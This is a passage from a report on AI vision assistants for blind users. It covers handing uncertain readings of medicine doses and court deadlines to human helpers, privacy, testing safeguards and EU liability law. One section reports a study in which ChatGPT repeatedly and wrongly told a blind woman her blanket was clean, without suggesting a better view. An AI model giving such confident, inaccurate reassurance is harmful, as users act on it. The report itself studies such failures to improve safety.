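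One VisionPal participant wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" instead of missing information. That is reasonable for eye colour, but more dangerous for a warfarin dose, since Thomas may remember the number and forget the caveat. If the assistant has narrowed the strength to two possibilities, it can name both and tell him not to act on either until someone has checked.

### Who can take over

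The best person to ask depends on what is in doubt. Somebody with good eyesight can read a smudged date, but may not know what a court means by an "answer".

| Helper | Availability | Cost | Privacy | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted volunteer | Day and night | Free | A stranger sees the item and the company records the call | Reading clear print, aiming the camera | No guaranteed skill |
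| Trained visual interpreter | Long hours, by app | Often a paid plan | A stranger sees the item, under company rules | Long documents and forms | Can't give medical or legal advice |
| Relative or friend | Varies | Free | Someone the user knows learns the contents | Private papers, familiar items | May be away or careless |
| Pharmacist | Mostly opening hours | Usually free | Already has the prescription | Medicine, strength and instructions | Can't see the bottle by phone |
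| Lawyer or legal aid | Often days | Free to expensive | Professional duty of confidentiality | Deadlines, contracts and court papers | May come too late |

A pharmacist is usually the best person to ask about a prescription because they can check the pharmacy's record, which doesn't depend on the photo. But a user who suspects the bottle contains the wrong tablets needs someone who can look at them.

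Volunteers are the easiest to reach. Be My Eyes offers free help from volunteers around the clock in 185 languages, according to its App Store page. It connects each caller to the first available volunteer who speaks their language. Users can also call a volunteer from a Be My AI chat.

However, the company's safety tips for volunteer calls tell users not to share information about their medicines, health or finances, and not to show their address. A user who follows all of the company's advice can't ask either the AI or a volunteer to read a new box of tablets. If they have no trusted friend or relative nearby and the pharmacy is closed, the company offers them no other way to get it read.

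### Human readers also make mistakes

Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes told Hadley, a US organisation for people with vision loss, that the service handled more than a million calls a year and that "well over 90%" were successful. He attributed most of the failures to connection problems. The success rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a caller who hears the wrong dose may well consider the call a success.

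Buckley also said there were more than 7.4 million volunteers. At about a million calls a year, the average volunteer would answer about one every seven years. Some must answer far more often, but many callers will reach someone with almost no practice.

People also struggle with bad photos. Garg and colleagues found that some captions sighted crowdworkers had written for blind people's photos identified the product wrongly or left out details. They couldn't use the captions as an answer key, so four researchers labelled the products themselves, searching online when they were unsure. They kept 1,130 of the 1,696 flawed product photos they started with. The ones they dropped included every photo whose product they couldn't identify.

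Sending a bad photo to a person may therefore not help much. A helper on live video has a better chance of reading the text because they can ask for another view. Someone in the same room may do better still. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite navigation trials in which in-person help was faster and led to fewer errors than remote help, though reading a label is a different task.

Nobody appears to have measured how often volunteers, interpreters or relatives misread medicine labels. Without those figures, a designer can't assume that handing a request to a person always makes the answer more accurate. A human helper may be useful mainly because their mistakes are less likely to match the model's.

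### ChatGPT and a volunteer look for a stain

Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, compared an AI assistant with a volunteer on the same task. They filmed Laura, a blind woman in Denmark who had spilled something on her bed and wanted to know whether it had stained the blanket. She first tried ChatGPT's voice mode with the phone's camera on.

ChatGPT told Laura that the blanket looked clean. When she moved the camera closer, it again reported no stains and added, "i think you're good to go". She kept moving the phone, pushing clothes aside and asking again. ChatGPT never suggested a better angle or told her where to look next, and she didn't find the stain.

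She then called a Be My Eyes volunteer, whom the researchers call Morgan. Morgan didn't see a stain at first either, but she kept looking. She asked Laura to back up and put a hand on the blanket, then to touch the camera, place her hand directly beneath it and move to the right. This let Laura match what she felt with what Morgan saw, and they found the stain.

Both assistants began with the same wrong answer, but Morgan treated it as a reason to get a better view. The same approach could help with a medicine bottle, where the missing words are often around the side.

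This was one person doing one task, and Morgan had the advantage of going second, after Laura had cleared away some of the clothes. Rudaz and colleagues chose the two recordings as typical of a larger collection but don't give success rates. AI assistants have also improved in this respect. Google's Guided Vision, which the study didn't test, tells users how to move the camera.

### Privacy from people and from companies

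Many people would rather not have a person read their private papers. In the survey reported by Hanuschock and Silverman, 60% of users preferred AI for sensitive information if it kept the images private. Only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred it if the images went to a technology company.

The question didn't distinguish between kinds of human reader, and a user may feel very differently about a husband, a pharmacist and a stranger on a video call. So the results don't show that 83% of disabled users would accept a volunteer when the alternative was a company's AI.

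People have two separate worries about privacy. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, more than half of the 86 respondents would mostly use AI when personal privacy mattered most, but 40 would mostly use a human when data privacy mattered most. One respondent explained the preference for AI by saying, "If I ask a human, someone will know." Another pointed out that a person can share information with only so many others, while using AI may give more companies access to it.

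An assistant that runs entirely on the phone could address both worries, though small models may misread text more often. Calling a volunteer would not resolve either one, because a stranger sees the document and Be My Eyes records the call. The company's terms also give it a permanent licence to use the recording.

People may see the images even when the user relies on AI. Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs* reports that Meta employees may be able to access footage from the glasses. The assistant should therefore tell the user, before a hand-over, who will see the image and what the company will keep. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend explaining this in the chat, so users don't have to understand a long privacy policy.

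### What to pass on

A good hand-over saves the user from starting again, but it shouldn't lead the helper to repeat the assistant's mistake. Someone who looks at a smudged digit after hearing "Does this say 18?" is more likely to read it as an 8. The assistant should ask for the helper's reading before it gives its own.

Suppose Maria's assistant reads the deadline on her court notice as 18 March, but isn't sure of the second digit. With her permission, it could hand the question to her sister like this:

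1. It sends the original photo at full size, because a shrunken copy may have lost the detail that matters. It marks the doubtful line and covers the rest unless Maria wants to share it.
2. It asks, "What date do you see in this line?" It also offers a live video call in case the photo isn't clear enough.
3. Her sister answers, "13 March." Only then does the assistant tell her that it read 18 March and ask her to look again.
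4. She still reads 13 March. The assistant tells Maria, "Your sister read 13 March twice. I read 18 March. The court can confirm the date."

The assistant shares its own reading in step 3 because Maria's sister could be wrong. It also tells Maria who read what, so that she doesn't mistake her sister's reading for confirmation from the court. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure with vision assistants, and the extra step may be too slow for an urgent question.

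A lawyer needs to see more than one line of the document, because a condition on the second page could change what Maria has to do. The assistant should send photos of every page along with its transcript, and label the transcript as machine-made. If it sent only the transcript, the lawyer might give otherwise good advice based on the wrong date.

A pharmacist can look up the strength on Thomas's record without seeing the photo. Thomas should ask, "What strength do you have on record for me?" before he mentions that his assistant read 7.5 mg. If the record lists 2.5 mg, he should then report the 7.5 mg reading, because the pharmacy may have printed the wrong label or given him the wrong tablets.

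If the helper doesn't answer, the assistant should tell the user that the question is still open and suggest the safest way to wait. Maria, for example, can treat the earlier date as her deadline. There is no equally simple rule for medicines, since missing a dose can also be dangerous, so the assistant should suggest an out-of-hours pharmacy or a medical helpline. If someone has already taken the wrong medicine, it should direct them to a poison centre or the emergency services at once.

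Handing over to a remote person is too slow at a crossing signal, so the assistant should decline to say whether it is safe to cross and suggest asking someone nearby.

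## Testing whether the safeguards work

A vision assistant can still let too many wrong readings through even if it has an accurate model, a photo check and a confirmation step. An assessor needs to test these parts together, with blind people using the product, and count how often someone acts on a wrong reading. Published studies of medicine recognition rarely do this.

### Ninety-one studies of medicine recognition

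*Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) reviewed 91 studies from the past ten years. Most of the systems studied find or name loose tablets in a picture, and only nine studies dealt mainly with reading text. The review found little testing on independently collected photos, on medicines absent from the training data, or in clinics.

The accuracy of two of the systems varied widely with the photos used to test them. Ashraf and colleagues tested a tablet recogniser built with a Microsoft tool, first on their own test photos and then on separate clinical ones. Its precision (the share of its identifications that were right) fell from 98.7% to 83.1%, and its recall (the share of tablets it found and named correctly) fell from 95.1% to 71.4%. A system by Nguyen Thi My and colleagues was right 96% of the time on one public collection of tablet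 photos and 60% on another.

Large numbers of images can also be misleading. One team altered 480 photos by computer to produce 61,440. Altered copies are useful for training, but they don't add any new bottles, kitchens or users.

Two of the 91 studies in the review are by Sachin and Karthikeyan, who appear to have rated all the studies, including their own, on a scale they devised. This is a reason to doubt the ratings, but it doesn't affect the two drops in accuracy. The review found no proof that any of this software reduces medication errors.

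### Building the test set

The photos should come from blind and low-vision people using their own phones at home. An assessor can send them real bottles, boxes and letters with invented names and details. This protects their privacy, and the assessor knows the text on every item even if the photo is unreadable.

Garg and colleagues excluded photos of printed papers, of more than one product, and of products they couldn't identify. Those exclusions made sense for measuring how well models name products, but a safety test needs to include all three kinds of photo.

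| Include | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed photos | Half of the dose is out of the picture | Report what is missing |
| Look-alike pairs | Warfarin 1 mg and warfarin 10 mg | Read both correctly |
| Curved bottles | The instructions continue round the side | Ask for another view |
| Handwriting | A pharmacist has written "weekly" beside the print | Read it, or report that there is handwriting |
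| Papers with several pages | Page 2 of a court notice is missing | Report the missing page |
| Unexpected items | A foreign medicine, or an empty bottle | Avoid naming a familiar product instead |

Look-alike test items are most useful in matched pairs that differ in only one detail, such as a digit, a decimal point or the word "not". The assessor gives credit only if the assistant reads both items correctly. If one label says "Take one tablet" and the other says "Take half a tablet", an assistant that always guesses "Take one tablet" gets one label right but receives no credit.

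*A dataset of medication images with instance segmentation masks* (Chu, Hirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8,262 images of 32 kinds of tablet, intended to make tests of loose tablets more realistic. Most existing collections show one tablet at a time in good light. This one includes small white tablets that look nearly identical and tablets that overlap in a weekly pill organiser. On a standard score for finding and naming objects, the models the researchers trained reached 99.5% on a part of the collection with three kinds of tablet, but only 80.1% on the part with all 32. The researchers took the photos with a good phone, so tablets in blind users' photos would probably be even harder to identify.

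An assessor needs a random sample of photos from ordinary requests to measure how often the assistant makes errors, and a separate set of deliberately hard photos to find where it is weak. Combining the two would give a misleading error rate, because look-alike pairs might make up half of the hard set but only a few of users' real requests. Both sets should stay private, because a model may have been trained on photos already online.

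### When a wrong dose scores well

Researchers often grade image descriptions by comparing their words with a reference text. Suppose the reference for Thomas's bottle is "Warfarin 2.5 mg tablets. Take half a tablet once a day at 6 pm." If the assistant makes the dangerous mistake of reading 2.5 mg as 25 mg, 13 of its 14 words still match, or 93%. If it correctly answers "Half of a 2.5 milligram warfarin pill every evening at six", only 5 of its 11 words match, or 45%, so the correct answer gets about half the score of the dangerous one.

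Garg and colleagues found that standard measures such as BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr mainly measure how well two texts match and are unreliable for judging whether product details are correct. Another AI model can do the grading quickly, but it may be too lenient about small errors, such as describing Coke Zero as Diet Coke.

Grading each important detail separately is safer. Software can compare the strength, date or amount with the known answer, after treating "2.5 mg" and "2.5 milligrams" as the same. People can grade the instructions and warnings. Garg's four graders first practised on the same 200 descriptions, and their agreement reached 0.859 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They forgave minor spelling mistakes, which is reasonable for a product like crisps. Graders of medicine labels need to be stricter, because a few letters can separate the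 names of different drugs, such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine.

### Seven measures

Suppose an assessor collects 2,000 requests about medicine labels. The model misreads the label in 100 of them in a way that could cause serious harm and reads the other 1,900 correctly. The quality gate stops 50 of the wrong readings, but it also stops 190 of the correct ones. Users hear the remaining 50 wrong readings, catch 25 and act on the other 25.

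| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful error rate | Readings with a dangerous error, before any check | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| Coverage | Requests that get an answer | 1,760 of 2,000 (88%) |
| Correct readings blocked | Correct readings the user never hears | 190 of 1,900 (10%) |
| Wrong readings that reach the user | Dangerous errors that pass the automatic checks | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) |
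| Wrong readings acted on | Dangerous errors that nobody catches | 25 of 2,000 (1.25%) |
| Time per task | Time until the user has a usable answer or gives up, including retakes | Measured with users |
| Consistency | Items the assistant reads correctly on every try | Measured with repeats |

No single measure is enough, because an assistant that refused every request would have no wrong readings but also zero coverage. The base of each percentage also matters. The 50 wrong readings are 2.5% of requests but 2.8% of the 1,760 answers, and someone who has just heard an answer needs the second figure.

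Consistency matters because two assistants with the same accuracy can fail differently. Suppose both are right on 90% of tries. One always misreads the same 10% of labels, so asking again never helps. The other has a 10% chance of misreading any label on each try. It would read only 59% of labels correctly five times in a row, but its answers would change, which warns the user.

### How many clean readings are enough

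A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent readings are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Readings, all correct | The error rate could still be as high as |
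|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An assessor needs about 3,000 readings with no dangerous errors to show that an assistant makes fewer than one such error in 1,000 readings. If there is one error, the assessor needs about 4,700 readings, and if there are two, about 6,300. The assessor should choose the number of readings beforehand instead of stopping when the results look good.

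Small tests can miss high error rates. GPT-4o recognised all 20 medicine packages in the 2024 test by Bazzari and Bazzari, but a model that failed on one package in eight would still get all 20 right about 7% of the time.

The readings also have to be independent. Three thousand photos of the same 30 bottles are not 3,000 separate trials, because a bottle that is hard to read once will probably be hard to read again. Jayaraman's rebuilt prescription app gave no wrong medicine names on 49 photos, but those photos showed only 15 prescriptions. Counting prescriptions puts the upper limit on its error rate at 18%, while counting photos would put it at about 6%. Jayaraman therefore calculated the study's margins of error by prescription, not by photo.

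All 3,000 readings must also come from the category the claim is about, such as medicine labels.

### Multiplying the safeguards

In the example with 2,000 requests, the model misreads 5%, the gate stops half of those, and users catch half of the rest. That leaves an uncaught misreading in 5% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25% of requests, or one in 80.

A company might test the gate and the users only separately, find that each catches half of all errors, and multiply the miss rates to estimate that a quarter of errors get past both. That estimate is correct only if users are as good at catching the errors the gate misses as the ones it stops. They are probably worse, because the same errors tend to be hard for both to catch.

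Suppose 50 of the 100 wrong readings are obvious, such as garbled text, and 50 are subtle, such as one wrong digit in a clear-looking number. The gate and the users each catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so each would catch half of the 100 when tested alone.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Left after the gate | 5 | 45 | 50 |
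| Left after the user | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

Users now act on 41 wrong readings (2.05% of requests) instead of 25. They catch only 18% of the errors they hear, because the gate has already removed most of the easy ones. The rate would rise to 2.5% if users could catch only the errors that the gate already removes, and fall to zero if they caught every error it misses.

The assessor can't tell which of these is closest to the truth from two catch rates measured separately. They have to run the whole product and count the errors that remain, or at least test users on errors that have already passed the gate.

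The count should also cover each task until it ends, including any retaken photos. In the example, the gate stops 240 requests, and most of those users will take another photo. If the retakes fail at the same rate as the first photos, users will act on another three wrong readings. The true number is probably higher, because labels that were hard to photograph the first time are likely to be hard to photograph again.

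### A user study with planted errors

Researchers should test the safeguards by giving blind participants a version of the assistant that reads most items correctly but gets chosen details wrong. Waiting for natural errors would take too long and could hurt people. The planted errors should be believable, such as reading 100 mg as 200 mg, an error Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found in ordinary use.

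Participants need a task in which they act on the assistant's answer. With medicines, they could sort harmless dummy tablets into a pill organiser, and researchers would record what goes into each compartment. With an invented court notice, they could enter the deadline in a calendar and phone a number that a researcher answers. A small bonus for each task done correctly and in reasonable time would give them a reason to avoid both mistakes and delays.

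Researchers should never plant errors about a participant's own medicines or letters, even briefly. They should tell participants at the start that some readings will be wrong, without revealing which, and go through the errors with them afterwards. This warning will make people more alert than usual, so the study will probably overstate how many errors they would catch at home.

Errors should also be rare. If one reading in four is wrong, participants will expect errors, whereas a real user may have heard fifty correct readings in a row. A study that lasts several weeks, with a few planted errors, would be closer to ordinary use. Most readings also have to be correct so that researchers can measure how often people reject correct ones.

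Participants should know some of the dummy medicines from practice sessions, and others should be new to them. The group should include older people, people who lost their sight recently, and people who don't read braille. Each person should use the assistant with and without the safeguard, in random order and with different items each time.

Such a study needs more participants than most research on vision assistants has had. Researchers need about 170 planted errors for each version of the product to reliably distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 65% catch rate. If each participant hears four errors per version, the study needs at least 43 participants, and more if some are much better than others at noticing errors.

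### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested, so the company should repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or how much the app shrinks photos.

The fairest way to compare two versions is to run both on the same stored photos. Jayaraman first used separate sets of photos and concluded that better OCR made the prescription app find fewer medicines, but withdrew the claim after running both versions on the same photos.

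After an update, the assessor should compare individual readings as well as the total number of errors. Suppose the old version makes 20 errors on 1,000 photos and the new one makes 15. The new version may have corrected 12 of the old errors and introduced seven new ones. If the seven are all wrong doses and the 12 were wrong soup flavours, the update has made the assistant more dangerous.

Stored photos become less useful once developers have tuned the product to them, so each retest should include new ones. The live product also needs checking, because a company that uses another firm's model may not know when that model changes. Running 50 known photos every day would almost certainly reveal a jump in the error rate from near zero to 10%, but would have only a 39% chance on any one day of revealing a rise to 1%.

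### Reports of wrong readings

Even a large test will miss some errors, so users need an easy way to report them. A report should contain what the assistant read, the model version, the checks that ran, what the user did and how they discovered the mistake. It should include the photo only if the user agrees. Near misses are worth reporting too, since the same error could harm the next person.

The number of user error reports is a poor measure of safety. If users notice half of all errors and report one in 20 of those, ten reports represent about 400 errors. A company can get a better estimate by asking some users for permission to check a random sample of the assistant's readings for them.

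The law requires reports mainly from makers of medical devices. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. In the European Union, they generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. The maker of an app that isn't a medical device may have no such duty, but users can still report a medication error to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices.

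### When an assistant counts as a medical device

In both places, the answer depends mostly on what the maker intends the product to do, as shown by its advertising, instructions and design.

US law treats products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as medical devices. An app that reads any printed text aloud, including medicine labels, is probably a general-purpose product. An app that calculates a dose, or that its maker promotes for checking that a patient has the right tablets, is much more likely to be a medical device. The exemption for some software that supports medical decisions covers software for health professionals, not patients. The Food and Drug Administration also has a low-risk category, "electronic vision aid", for devices that turn images into sound or touch for medical purposes. Makers can usually sell these without the agency's approval.

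The EU definition is broader in that it includes products intended to compensate for a disability. A maker that presents its assistant as a medical aid for blindness could fall under the rules even if it never mentions medicines. General-purpose software is not covered, so it is unclear whether the rules apply to an app that describes scenes to anyone. An outside body must normally assess software before sale if it counts as a device and provides information for treatment decisions. The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in December 2025, including to how they classify software.

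This approach gives companies a reason to warn people against using an app to read doses, because the warning helps them argue that the app isn't a medical device. They may then avoid the testing that a device would need, even though many people will still use the app to read doses.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI, even if they weren't at fault. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules, but the new ones expressly cover stand-alone software, as heise online's *Software providers beware* explains.

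The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. All 27 member states should have put them into national law by the next day, but many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. An injured person generally can't use a directive against a company, so where a country is late, its old law will mostly continue to apply.

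An app already on sale can come under the new rules if an update or an AI system's continued learning changes it substantially. The law then treats it as a new product from the date of the change, according to DataGuidance. Replacing the model behind a vision assistant might well count as a substantial change, which is another reason to test the assistant again before making the switch.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and Reed Smith advises companies to find out where they keep their design and testing records. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the harm, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, and the company then has to prove otherwise. A blind man who took the wrong dose would probably need this help, since he can't examine the model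 himself.

He would still have to overcome a serious objection. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court decided, under the old rules, that printing harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A company might argue that a misread dose is also just wrong information. Courts will have to decide, but the better argument seems to be that the software is meant to read labels, so a misreading is a failure of the software itself.

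Warnings and terms of service will protect companies less than before. Under the directive, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, and a contract can't remove the company's liability to the injured person. A waiver like the one in the Be My Eyes terms would therefore not stop a claim under these rules, though a court could reduce the compensation if the user had been careless.

The rules cover death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. Someone who took ten times their dose of warfarin could claim. If Maria lived in the EU and lost her apartment because her assistant misread a date, she probably couldn't claim for the cost of moving. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to revive a proposal for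 separate AI liability rules.
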